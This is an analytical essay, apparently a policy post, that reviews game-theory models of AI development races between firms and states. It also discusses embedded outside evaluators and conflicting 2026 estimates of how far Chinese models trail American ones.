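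But if the rival builds anyway, a side should join in as long as only the winner's AI can do harm, because joining adds no danger and gives it a chance of winning. The post's author points out in the comments that this changes if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. For example, suppose losing safely is worth −1 and either AI can independently destroy everything. If p exceeds about 11 percent, holding back is then better even when the rival builds. A state in this position can hold back without trusting its rival, but it needs to believe the danger is real.

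### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), examines when two self-interested states would both pause work on superintelligence. Each state either races, which carries a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster harms both states by C, which can be much larger than the value of winning.

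If both states make the same choice, the more capable one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap between them. A state that races while its rival pauses is treated as if its capability were 0.15 higher. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in the formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one wins. Decisiveness is the reciprocal of σ, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

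Their formulas give four possible outcomes. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, the outcome depends on the gap and on the cost of disaster, here given as a multiple of the value of winning safely:

| Capability gap | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
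| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the third column, a pause lasts only if each state trusts the other to keep to it. Trust can decide whether states pause across the widest range of possible harm when they are equally capable. A state that is clearly ahead may pause without any promise from its rival, but a state that is clearly behind has the most to gain by racing, so it must fear disaster more before it will stop.

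Pausing is easier when luck matters more, because racing gains a state less when the winner is hard to predict. For two equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the cost at which both could pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and the cost above which both would certainly pause from 8.9 to 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage also helps. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the same two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the gap. They suspect that uncertainty about it would make a moratorium easier, and a simple case supports them. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, but neither knows which one. A mutual pause is then possible once the cost reaches 0.7 and certain once it exceeds 2.0. If someone publishes a comparison that identifies the follower, the follower will race unless the cost is at least 3.6, because it now knows that its chance of winning by ordinary means is only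 12 percent.

A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and gets the winner's advantage. The model also assumes that careful development removes all risk. If a careful winner could still lose control, pausing would be less attractive, and states might prefer an agreement that nobody build superintelligence.

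Roussel and colleagues argue that officials' fear of disaster is growing, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. These show concern, but they don't show that officials think losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. A government can open a safety institute and still think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

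### Which assumptions fit AI

The models measure a lead by how much extra precaution the leader can take before losing it, whereas published comparisons usually give points or months. Suppose taking every precaution would delay a developer by six months compared with taking none. A three-month lead then counts as 0.5, and with enmity of 1 the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a 50 percent risk. If full precautions would cause a three-year delay, the same lead counts as only 0.08 and the risk is 92 percent. A company therefore learns little about how careful it can be from a comparison that puts it three months ahead, unless it also knows how long the safety work will take.

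Decisiveness is probably low in ordinary commercial competition, where leads are short and several companies earn money at once, but it could be much higher if AI began to improve itself quickly. Beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival expects a decisive race, even if it doesn't expect one itself. Politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything may therefore make a race more dangerous, whether or not they are right.

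Enmity varies between pairs of rivals. Amodei's remarks in Davos suggest that he would mind losing to Google DeepMind much less than losing to a Chinese company. A comparison of two American companies may therefore do less harm than one that shows the same gap between an American company and a Chinese one.

The models' least realistic assumption is that capabilities stay fixed during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. But AI companies have raised enormous sums during the race, and a good ranking can help them raise more. The models leave out this way of speeding up, so they may understate the harm from publishing comparisons. They also leave out regulators and customers, who might use a comparison to demand more safety.

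A closely matched race is also dangerous in these models only because a team can still pull ahead by cutting corners. Gan's model of three companies illustrates this. If every company published all its capability research immediately, they would always be level. No company could gain a lead by hurrying, so they would slow to the pace that suited them jointly. Real companies that published their research would still keep some of it back, and others would need time to copy the rest.

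### What a single choice leaves out

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel, each side chooses only once. An AI company chooses again with every system it trains, so a leader could begin with full precautions and drop some only if the follower came close, or it could answer a rival's restraint with restraint. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, depends on the possibility of such responses. They argue that no competitor is certain to race, and that each is much less likely to race if the other holds back.

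A developer that chooses only once, as in these models, also has no reason to protect its reputation. In practice, if a company exaggerates its capability today, people may not believe its next announcement. Developers in the models also can't decide whether to publish. A real company that is well ahead may want to show it so that its rivals give up, while one that is behind may prefer to keep quiet. Rivals can draw conclusions from the silence, so keeping capabilities private may hide less than the models assume.

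The assumption that each side chooses only once affects the results about information most. Under this assumption, knowing more about a rival can help a developer decide how many corners to cut, but it can't help the developer notice that the rival has broken a promise to be careful. Noticing a broken promise matters in models where firms can respond to each other over time, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

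## Whether rivals who can see each other can slow down together

A firm that can change its speed at any time can match a rival's restraint or respond to cheating, but only once it notices. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out how quickly it has to notice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again, and the danger is that one secretly speeds up. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and the hard part is getting either firm to stop first.

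### Keeping level with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which covers both alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g, which is below full speed. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the chance of a disaster per unit of time.

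A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both firms have just caught up with safety. They can *pace*, moving at speed g so that they never get ahead of safety, or they can race, which adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they also face the hazard. When the hazard is lower than this extra growth, both firms are better off racing. When it is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm with a small lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, because the growth it gives up is worth less than the safety it gains.

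For example, if g is 0.5, α is 1, β is 0.5, the firms discount future profits at a rate of 1, and the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, the two limits are 0.25 and 0.5. An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Racing only |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.5 | Pacing only |

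In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

Faster progress in safety lowers both limits. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.125 and 0.25, and two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would move from the middle row to the bottom one.

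The firms' starting point also matters. If capability is already far above safety, both firms lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race on. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms in the example wait only if their capability is less than about 0.16 above safety, a gap that safety would close in about 0.32 units of time. Amodei warned in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". If he is right, slowing down together may be in the companies' interest for only a limited time.

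### How long a firm can cheat unnoticed

So far, each firm has been able to see the other's capability immediately. The paper then assumes that a rival learns of a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed detection lag, L. Until then, the model earns nothing and poses no danger.

In one scenario, both firms are pacing, and each plans to continue until it sees the other speed up, and then to race forever. One of them secretly goes to full speed. Its rival sees nothing unusual for L units of time and keeps to the slow pace, so the cheater gets ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the cheater keeps its lead, and the extra profit that comes with it, until disaster strikes.

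Cheating pays if its value, B(L), is greater than the value of pacing, P(0). For middling hazards, the longest lag that pacing can survive is therefore the solution to

B(L) = P(0)

In the example, P(0) is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 times a firm's current rate of profit. With a hazard of h, the value of cheating is

B(L) = (1 − x)/(0.25 + h) + x/(0.5 + h), where x = e^(−(0.25 + h)L)

The first term is what the cheater earns before its rival notices, and the second is what it earns afterwards. A longer lag makes x smaller, which gives greater weight to the more profitable period before discovery.

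| Hazard | Cheating, if the rival notices at once | Cheating, if the rival never notices | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 2.22 | none: the firms race anyway |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 1.54 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | no limit |

Pacing is worth 1.33 in every row. At any hazard below 0.25, such as 0.2, cheating is worth more than that even if the rival notices immediately, so no amount of visibility is enough to sustain pacing. From 0.5 upwards, cheating is worth no more than pacing even if the rival never notices. Visibility matters only between 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.3, for instance, a lag of 0.5 would raise the value of cheating to 1.39, and the rivals would stop pacing.

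The maximum lags also show how big a lead must be to tempt a firm. A lead that raises later profits by 7 percent is enough at a hazard of 0.3, but at 0.4 the lead must raise them by 33 percent.

These lags are in the model's own units of time. In the example, one unit is the time in which a firm at full speed would multiply its profits by about 2.7 if its rival stood still. Anthropic's revenue grew about a hundredfold from 2023 to 2025, which would make a unit roughly five months. But the firm also discounts profits one unit in the future by 63 percent, which would make a unit ten years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. No single conversion fits both, so a regulator can't use the example to work out how many weeks of secrecy are too many.

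Short lags also don't guarantee a slowdown. In this version of the model, which uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the hazard and lag. If its rival will race regardless, a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down. Better visibility can make a joint slowdown possible, but the firms need some other reason to begin one.

### Who stops first

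*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop. The danger comes from building more advanced technology, not from using what already exists, so it ends once both firms have stopped. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

If each firm learns of the other's progress instantly and knows that the other is rational, neither will go past the point at which it would stop even if its rival stood still and let it pull ahead. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

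This reasoning is weaker when each firm is slow to learn what the other is doing. A firm that stops may have to wait a long time for its rival to notice, while its profits shrink and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, though other equilibria also exist.

Even when news travels fast, each firm would still like to stop second, because it would end up slightly ahead. But that lead is limited to the progress it can make before the news arrives, and both firms lose value while both continue, so neither gains by holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when monitoring is fast, the firms overshoot the ceiling on average by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

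Distrust can undo this if each firm suspects that the other would never stop, whatever it saw. The paper calls such a rival "crazy", though the rival might just think the danger is imaginary. In the paper's numerical example, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. As a multiple of its current rate of profit, a firm's payoff is 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

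Now suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is willing to stop at only 0.09 to 1, a chance of about 8.3 percent. The values of its options are:

| Average delay of news | Stop now, if a willing rival stops now too | Wait for news, if a willing rival stops now | Stop first, if a willing rival waits for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

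When news takes 4 units on average to arrive, two willing firms can stop together, because waiting for proof is worth less than stopping now. When it takes 1 unit, each firm prefers to wait for proof. But if both wait, the proof never arrives, and stopping first is worth only 1.07, compared with 1.18 for racing. Both firms then race until disaster, even if both were willing to stop. At 0.5 units, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing, so one of them may do it.

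Better monitoring therefore makes things worse before it helps. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium, and stopping first isn't worthwhile until the delay falls below about 0.56. Even then the guarantee is weak, because the paper's upper limit on the chance that two willing firms both race forever is about 90 percent at a delay of 0.5 and still 30 percent with almost instant news.

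In this example, firms fall into the trap only if they put the chance of a willing rival between about 7 and 12 percent. If the hazard were 0.55 instead of 1, the range would be about 53 to 57 percent under the paper's formulas. Both ranges are narrow, so the model gives little reason to withhold information from rivals.

Distrust is the larger problem. At the lower hazard, if two firms each saw a 50 percent chance that the other was willing to slow down, they would always race to disaster unless news arrived within about 2.4 units of time on average. At the higher hazard, even instant news would not help firms that put that chance below about 5 percent. Evidence that a rival has kept earlier promises to slow down could therefore be as useful as quick reports of what it is doing now.

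### What rivals would have to learn

The usual comparisons of released models, such as leaderboards, don't provide this kind of evidence. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm knows how capable its rival's model is once the rival deploys it, so only information about internal models can shorten the detection lag.

A company can have a model internally for months before releasing it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. A company may have a good reason for such a delay, but a comparison of only generally released models would have been about four months out of date.

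A rival's slowdown is just as hard to see. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify this, since nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to match the delay has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how long it is.

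To help rivals slow down together, a publication would have to report how capable each company's best internal model is and when the company starts its large training runs. Someone outside the company would have to verify this information and publish it promptly. The publication could leave out methods, because a rival only needs to know whether the others are keeping to the agreed pace.

The closest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how fast they were progressing. This shows that rival companies will sometimes let one organisation look inside all of them at about the same time. However, the report came out on 19 May, so even its latest observations were weeks old. It also assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies,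 and nobody had agreed on a pace for METR to check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside an AI company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei called them the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests them for the same purpose. If an evaluator reports on internal progress before deployment, the detection lag shrinks or disappears, and firms can sustain a slow pace in more situations.

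Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Evaluators from other organisations have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

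Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, and that Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. But an evaluator who works at several companies is best placed to tell each of them whether the others are keeping to an agreement. The companies would need to trust the same evaluators with their secrets, or at least let separate teams report on the same few measures.

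OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, and critics think these agreements fall short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and must approve in advance what Transluce sees. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms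 the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose any refusal to confirm.

These arrangements may well reveal dangerous behaviour in models, but they would not do much to shorten the detection lag. OpenAI's evaluators study alignment and safeguards, and METR's study of Anthropic's speed was separate from its embedded team, as Sam McCandlish said in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat. Also, if a company sped up just after its evaluators arrived and they reported only at the end of four months, it could gain a four-month lead before its rivals knew. Evaluators meant to support an agreement on pace would need the right to raise an alarm within days.

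Companies may also be least willing to give access to the information that matters most. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even well-meaning companies are withholding full access to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic, yet these would be among the earliest signs that a company was speeding up. A workable compromise might let evaluators see the details and publish only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit.

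A company gains little protection from admitting evaluators if its rivals don't. Rivals can more easily believe that it has slowed down, but it still can't tell whether they are speeding up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in federal legislation, which could cover all the leading American companies at once.

### Two firms and a known danger

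Both papers study only two firms. The result that instant visibility puts a ceiling on development also holds for more firms, but each additional firm must also be watched and trusted. China makes this harder, because evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell either company what a Chinese developer is doing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

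The assumption that hidden models bring neither profit nor danger is also doubtful. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and see this use as a key source of both benefits and risks. A company that secretly raced could use its new model to speed up its research. Its hidden lead might then grow faster than the equations allow, and pacing would hold only if lags were shorter. But if the model could also cause a disaster before its release, the company would face that danger sooner, making cheating less attractive.

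Another limitation of *Racing to Ruin* is its assumption that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. A real company can resume training, and its existing models may remain dangerous during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat to do so might support an earlier stop, but might also sustain a longer race. If the danger persisted after a stop, its rate of growth, rather than its level, would restrain firms. Suppose continuing for one more unit of time adds 0.05 to a permanent hazard, and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm that faces no danger yet would lose about 50 percent of its future value (0.05/0.1) by continuing, while a firm that already faces a hazard of 0.4 would lose only 10 percent (0.05/0.5). A firm in great danger therefore has less to lose by continuing, and may race for longer.

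The firms in both papers care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else. On the other hand, safety in that paper's model improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, while in practice safety researchers may need time with each new AI system before they can make it safer.

The firms also know the size of the hazard and agree on it, whereas AI companies have no agreed estimate of the danger or of how far safety research has got. If one firm in the earlier example believed the hazard was 0.2 and the other believed it was 0.4, the first would race however clearly it could see its rival. If an evaluator convinced the first firm that the true figure was 0.3, pacing would become possible, provided the detection lag was below 0.29.

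## How accurate the published comparisons are

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms may learn a rival's capabilities late, but they learn them accurately. Published comparisons are less reliable. In spring 2026, one estimate put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind American models, and another put it eight months behind. A government wondering whether it could delay by six months and stay ahead would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

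### How an index puts models and tests on one scale

Tests soon become too easy, and models are often tested on different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with both problems by estimating the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulty together. Epoch AI uses this approach to combine 41 tests into its Capabilities Index. The statistical method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

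In Epoch AI's formula, a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes:

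| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a new model has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent. That suggests a capability of 150, so the model should score about 59 percent on WeirdML. If it then scored 49 percent, which suggests a capability of 145, the best estimate would lie between 145 and 150. Epoch AI does this for all the models and tests at once, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. The calculation doesn't use release dates.

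Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this makes the index harder to interpret than METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. A single score also hides unevenness, since a model can be excellent at building websites and mediocre at finding security flaws.

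### From points to months

Few people know what a seven-point gap on an index means, so analysts convert it into time, usually by estimating how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. If the leader has been improving steadily, the gap in months is the gap in points divided by the leader's progress in points per month.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The last row below shows what would happen if the rate of progress doubled again.

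| Leader's progress per year | Time represented by a gap of 7 points | Points represented by a gap of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 14 months | 3 |
| 14 points | 6 months | 7 |
| 28 points | 3 months | 14 |

A follower that stayed seven points behind would therefore seem to be catching up if the gap were measured in months, because its lag would shrink from 14 months to 3. One that stayed six months behind would seem to be falling further behind if the gap were measured in points, so two analysts could honestly report opposite trends from the same data.

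The usual method also looks backwards. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A follower that is seven points behind and gains 10 points a year needs 8.4 months, even if the leader gained those seven points in six months. The forward-looking gap matters more to a country thinking of slowing down, but it is a forecast.

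Even the backward-looking gap is uncertain, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. K3 came out on 16 July and scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's scale. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March), so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But Epoch AI's 90 percent range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The low end would put K3 about seven months behind, and the high end about four months.

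### The 2026 figures side by side

In April, Stanford University's AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with a figure of 2.7 percent, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), published its estimate of the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses Artificial Analysis's scores and gives a much smaller estimate for the same model.

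Some newer figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. They are a fair guide to China's position because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Sources include the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI. The latest figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December. Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes for investors, produced the October figure, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

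| Month in 2026 | Source | Model and test | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford's AI Index | Best Chinese model, users' votes | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| April | yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
| July | Epoch AI's scores | Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
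| July | UK AISI | Two open-weight models, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% |
| November | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, earlier scores of closed models | 93 days |

The percentages are the least meaningful of these figures, though they look the smallest. Stanford's 2.7 percent gap comes from Arena's leaderboard, where the best models had ratings of about 1,500, so it amounts to about 40 points. With that lead, the American model would win about 56 percent of head-to-head votes. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but the American model's expected share of votes would stay the same.

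LiveBench does have a true zero, but its top models are getting close to the maximum of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a gap of 3 percent. But DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more marks than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Bloomberg Intelligence also noted that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, led with the 3 percent figure.

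### Why two and eight months can describe the same model

CAISI and Artificial Analysis tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on different things. CAISI used nine tests and gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Agents and short coding tasks made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, who sees the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

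V4 Pro did well on familiar public tests and badly on some of the others. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI rated V4 Pro 800 overall and GPT-5.5 1,260. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

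CAISI has an interest in the result, because its parent agency is supposed to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. Epoch AI has no such mandate, and its index puts V4 Pro even further behind, at 8.5 to 10.4 months.

A better objection is that V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and K2.6 scores 151.0 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 149.2 for V4 Pro. Using K2.6 would put China about six months behind in April instead of nine, although the two models' score ranges overlap. In Epoch AI's longer record, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

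CAISI and Artificial Analysis also disagree about the overall gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI found that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months, so V4 Pro's lag was typical. By Artificial Analysis's scores, the Chinese lag stayed at roughly 1.5 to 3.5 months from April to July.

### Kimi K3 and the months since

K3 prompted the most dramatic claims. The day after its release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which cited K3's win over both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Less than a month earlier, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had quoted David Sacks's estimate that America led by six to nine months.

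A week after the release, the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so 20 times on average.

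Axios and the governments could both be right, since building a web page and breaking into a browser are different skills. But the headline generalised from the skill at which K3 was best. The government assessment covered only cyber security, and its overall rating of K3 was based only on the browser test.

K3 fell from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index within weeks. A model can fall that fast without getting any worse, because its rank depends on how often rivals release models and on which models the index includes. On Epoch AI's index, seven American models that were already on the market, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, score higher than K3.

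The newest figures are still inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the best Chinese model and the leader was 12 points in late October, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests around then, so the two figures may not be comparable. The same article forecasts that the Chinese lag will grow to as much as nine months as America tightens its chip rules and companies guard against copying. The forecast is based partly on Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, which the article presents as a gap in "intelligence" although Barry measured only cyber capabilities.

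The lag in general capability at the end of 2026 seems most likely to be three to seven months. Raschka's figure is at the bottom of that range, and the top allows for the uncertainty in K3's score and for Chinese models' weaker results on private tests. These figures cover only models that the public can use.

### Errors that make a rival look closer

Developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and that none of the 35 tested cyber security, biology or handling very long texts.

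Training towards tests has a similar effect. A company can buy practice material that resembles a well-known test and train a model on it, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private tests may also be harder or cover different skills, so training towards tests may not explain the whole difference.

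American companies also train towards tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls a mild form of this standard across the industry and reports that many companies buy data for the tests on which they are behind. This training makes the follower look closer only when the follower does more of it than the leader, which is likely if companies concentrate on the tests they are losing. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

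Unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Mythos in early 2026, can hide even more of a lead. Suppose an American company holds its models back for four months and a Chinese company holds its own back for one. If the Chinese company releases an equally capable model five months after the American one, the public gap is five months, but the real gap is eight:

5 + 4 − 1 = 8

If the American company then shortened its delay to one month, America would seem to pull ahead by three months without making any extra progress. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models.

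Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, gives the model real abilities. A Chinese model can learn to write good code from Claude's answers, but it may be weaker at other tasks, and its developer might not have been able to get there alone. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results in cyber security. A developer that relies on distillation may also slow down as it approaches the leader, since there is less left to copy, and an estimate of the gap based on past results would not predict this.

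People also mistake resources for capability, and Qian examines several such claims. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. Chinese and American companies train mostly on the same, largely Western, internet, which undercuts the claim that surveillance gives China more data. Some well-known researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Adoption is also a poor measure of capability, because cheap Chinese models may win many users by being good enough rather than the best.

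### Errors that make a rival look further away

American companies also benefit from selective testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Arena's leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

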